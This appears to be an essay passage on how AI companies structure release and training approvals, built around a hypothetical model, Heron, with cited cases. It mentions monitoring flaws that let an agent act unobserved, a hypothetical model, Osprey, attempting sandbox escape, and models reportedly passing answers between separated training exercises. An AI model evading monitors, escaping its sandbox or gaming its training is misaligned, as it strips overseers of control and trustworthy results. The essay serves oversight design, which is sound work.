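In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. OpenAI may have something similar in mind, because its training guidelines include the heading "Dissents (pre-mortems)", according to thezvi.

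In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published a study in which they asked people to explain events, varying both whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were correct. Klein therefore misdescribed the study in 2007 when he wrote that it had found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Many articles about premortems repeat his figure.

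The study still suggests that people would give more answers if asked "Heron has helped someone carry out a serious attack. How did it happen?" than if asked "What might go wrong?" In a later experiment, Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. But if a premortem reduces confidence in every plan, it would also make good plans look worse.

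In a premortem on Heron, ten minutes would probably have been enough for somebody to suggest that an attacker had used the tools. Somebody might also have suggested that a safeguard had changed since the tests, which an engineer in the room could have confirmed. A premortem fails if the team lists thirty possible failures and then files the list away. Someone has to choose the most plausible few and either order a test or explain in the paper why the company can do without one.

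### Opening the raw results

An approver with direct access can open the raw results and question the people who produced them without their manager in the room. This is the best protection against a briefing author who deliberately leaves something out, because the approver has other sources of information.

No experiment seems to have tested this with approvers, but outside researchers have had similar access at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's agents. An agent could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said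 it had since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this.

These results show that people with direct access can find problems the company has missed, but not how much the access helped, because nobody gave similar researchers only OpenAI's summaries for comparison. The two researchers were also specialists with three weeks to look, and most executives have neither the training nor the time.

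Raw evidence can overwhelm even specialists. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

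An approver therefore needs a specialist to tell her where to look. If Heron's chief executive had read ten random transcripts from all 400, she would have had about a 27% chance of seeing a successful attack. If the lead specialist had told her to choose ten at random from the 60 long conversations, the chance would have been about 83%. The specialist should suggest which category of transcripts to read, but the approver should choose the transcripts herself, so that nobody can pick ten reassuring ones for her.

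Companies can also make access much less useful by restricting it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. One, Apollo Research, can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the four can read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A manager could restrict an approver in the same way by choosing which specialist she meets. Heron's two objectors should have had the right to attend any discussion of the release.

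Inside companies, an employee who writes a safety report should be able to tell the approver what she could not examine and what somebody asked her to remove. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI offers a model for this. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that also let Apollo say how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions.

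### Rules for approving between meetings

Researchers have not tested rules for out-of-session approval, so the following set is a proposal based on the cases in earlier sections:

1. Whoever asks for approval states what harm waiting would do and who set the deadline.
2. Nobody can approve a release until 24 hours after the full papers arrive.
3. Any approver can force a meeting, which can be a call.
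4. The approval expires after 14 days, or as soon as someone makes an important change to the model or its safeguards.
5. The next scheduled meeting reviews the decision, using the papers exactly as the approver saw them.

These rules should not apply to switching off a feature or pausing a run, which one person should be able to do immediately.

The third rule is based on Delaware law, under which a board cannot act by written consent if one director refuses to sign. The 24 hours give an approver time to read the paper, but she can still open it two minutes before replying. She should therefore also have to write a sentence about the main risk she is accepting, which Heron's chief executive could not have done from the page she had.

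Approvals need an expiry date because the evidence behind them goes out of date. Suppose there is a 3% chance each day that engineers change something important about a model's safeguards. The chance that nothing important has changed is about 65% after 14 days (0.97¹⁴) and 40% after 30. A time limit alone would not have helped with Heron, because engineers loosened the filter only a week after the tests. But companies adjust filters often, and an approval that lapsed after every small change would be useless. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should decide which changes are important enough to end an approval.

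Reviews conducted after urgent approvals also need deadlines. OpenAI has set deadlines for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. It allows six business days if a case is ready to publish and 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, but more complex cases can take longer. If these reviews had the same exception, the most serious ones could remain open indefinitely.

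The most likely failure is that every request gets treated as urgent. The board should see how many approvals the company gives between meetings and how often the stated reason for urgency was only a launch date the company set itself.

### Heron's paper, rewritten

Here is a flattering version of the page that Heron's chief executive might have received:

> Heron is our most capable model, and customers are eager to use it. It proved robust in two weeks of rigorous testing, in which our safeguards blocked 97% of attacks. The safety team supports release. Residual risk is low. We recommend approval today so that we can launch on Monday.

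A better version, with the same facts and some invented estimates, might look like this:

> The decision is whether to release Heron to everyone on Monday, release it on Monday to 300 vetted customers, or wait four weeks. Heron failed tests in which testers made 400 attempts to get help with a network attack, and 12 succeeded. In long conversations, 9 of 60 attempts succeeded, compared with 3 of the other 340. Nobody has tested Heron with its code-running tools switched on, which is how many customers will use it. Engineers loosened the filter a week after the tests, and nobody has repeated them, so failures may now be more common. Our five specialists separately estimated how likely Heron is to help someone carry out a serious attack within 90 days. Their estimates were 3–15% for a full release, 1–4% for the vetted customers, and 1–5% if we wait, fix the weakness and repeat the tests. The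 strongest objection came from Maya Lind, one of two specialists who want a delay: "Anyone with a spare hour gets through about one time in seven, and we know how to fix it." This approval lapses if anyone makes an important change to the model, its tools or its safeguards, if an outsider shows us an easier attack, or if we have not released Heron within 14 days. We attach the full report and all 400 transcripts, and Maya Lind and the lead specialist will take calls until 8pm.

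The new version still fits on one page. It leaves the decision to the chief executive, because the ranges for a limited release and a delay overlap almost completely. She might reasonably choose the limited release and keep the revenue from 300 customers. She would find it much harder to choose the full release without a defensible reason.

The risk ranges are the weakest part because they come from the judgement of five specialists, who might all be wrong in the same direction. But a range of 3–15% shows that their estimates differ by a factor of five, and the chief executive can ask the person who said 15% what the others overlooked. Naming Lind lets the approver call her, but it could also expose her to retaliation. An objector who fears retaliation should be able to submit the objection through the head of safety.

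A company could test this format cheaply before relying on it. It could take old releases whose problems it now understands and write both kinds of paper, using only what staff knew at the time. It could then give one kind, chosen at random, to each of several managers who had not worked on those releases. If the managers who read the fuller papers didn't notice more of the problems than the others did, the company would need a different format.

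### What changes for a training run?

Suppose the company is also training a second model, Osprey, and its leaders must decide whether to continue training it for another week. Osprey changes every day, and the danger comes mainly from what the model itself might do.

| Part of the paper | Releasing Heron | Continuing Osprey's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main results | Testers' attempts to misuse the finished model | This week's results beside last week's and the original forecast |
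| Missing evidence | Nobody tested Heron with its tools on | The monitoring system missed 8% of Osprey's activity |
| Residual risk | A serious attack by a user within 90 days: 3–15% | Osprey reaches a system outside its sandbox before the next review: 1–6% |
| Changes | Engineers loosened the filter | Researchers added tasks that reward finding security holes |
| Strongest objection | Long conversations are still a weakness | "Osprey tried to get out twice this week, and we do not know why" |
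| What ends the approval | An important change, an easier attack, or 14 days without a release | Seven days, another escape attempt, or skills well above the forecast |
| If nobody decides | Heron stays unreleased | Osprey's training pauses |

The last row matters most because it shows what happens if approvers do nothing. Heron's model would stay inside the company, but Osprey's training would continue unless a rule stopped it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, 凤凰网 reports. A company could also pause a run automatically when its approval expires.

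A run that has already cost a great deal is also hard to stop. Psychologists call the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, or invest more in it, escalation of commitment. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied this tendency in groups in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. Osprey's briefing paper should therefore leave out what the company has already spent and give only the cost of continuing, pausing or going back to an earlier version.

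The paper should also count attempts and near misses. Asianet Newsable describes one incident in which OpenAI found that models had used an internal software repository to pass answers between training exercises that should have been separate. An approver who heard only about escapes to the internet would not have learned that barriers inside the company's systems were also failing.

### Are the costs worth it?

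A 24-hour reading period would not have delayed Heron's Monday launch, because the paper arrived on Friday. A delay hurts a company more when a better paper shows that the model needs more work. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, the company also says that its pause in training hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether rivals applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any security incidents. Shared standards would help, because a company loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too, but some delays would still hurt it.

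Longer papers are a more manageable problem. Heron's second paper has about four times as many words as the first, but it would take only a minute or so longer to read. If the company adds a field after every incident, the paper could grow to many pages. To prevent this, it could require anyone who adds a field to remove one. Long reports are still useful as backing for the summary paper. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. An approver who relied on that conclusion would need one page listing those safeguards and showing which were already working.

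Dissent can become a ritual, especially if the same person has to object to every proposal. A company can look for signs of this by recording what each objection changed. If twenty objections in a row have not changed any test, condition or release date, either the proposals were excellent or decision-makers ignored the objections. But sincere warnings can also have no effect. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack said the company added no security protocols in response, according to a New York Times report carried by the Indian news site DT Next.

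Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. OpenAI suspected three safety researchers it later fired of telling an outsider about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of why it fired them. Anthropic gives METR staff "employee-like access" but excludes model designs. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI on devices that never left the building. An approval paper can be open about risk without revealing such secrets. Heron's chief executive needs to know that 9 of 60 long conversations succeeded, but the paper does not need to explain how to repeat them.

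Lawsuits are the hardest problem. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Florida used the AI industry's own warnings against OpenAI in its request for a court order, arguing that the company admits it does not fully know how its service works. A page signed by the chief executive that put the chance of a serious attack at 3–15% would be useful evidence for a lawyer suing the company.

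Staff who fear this will write "residual risk is low", or make the important points only by phone. But vague papers also carry legal risks. The transcripts would still exist, and a court might infer from an empty record that the directors never discussed safety. A paper that gave the risk, the alternatives and the reason for choosing one of them would help an executive who had acted reasonably, though not one who knew about the 15% failure rate and released Heron to everyone to meet a launch date.

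US aviation has reduced a similar fear among pilots, because the regulator generally cannot use their confidential safety reports to punish them. Lawmakers could give some protection to honest risk estimates in AI companies' approval papers, but they would have to avoid protecting companies that ignored those estimates.
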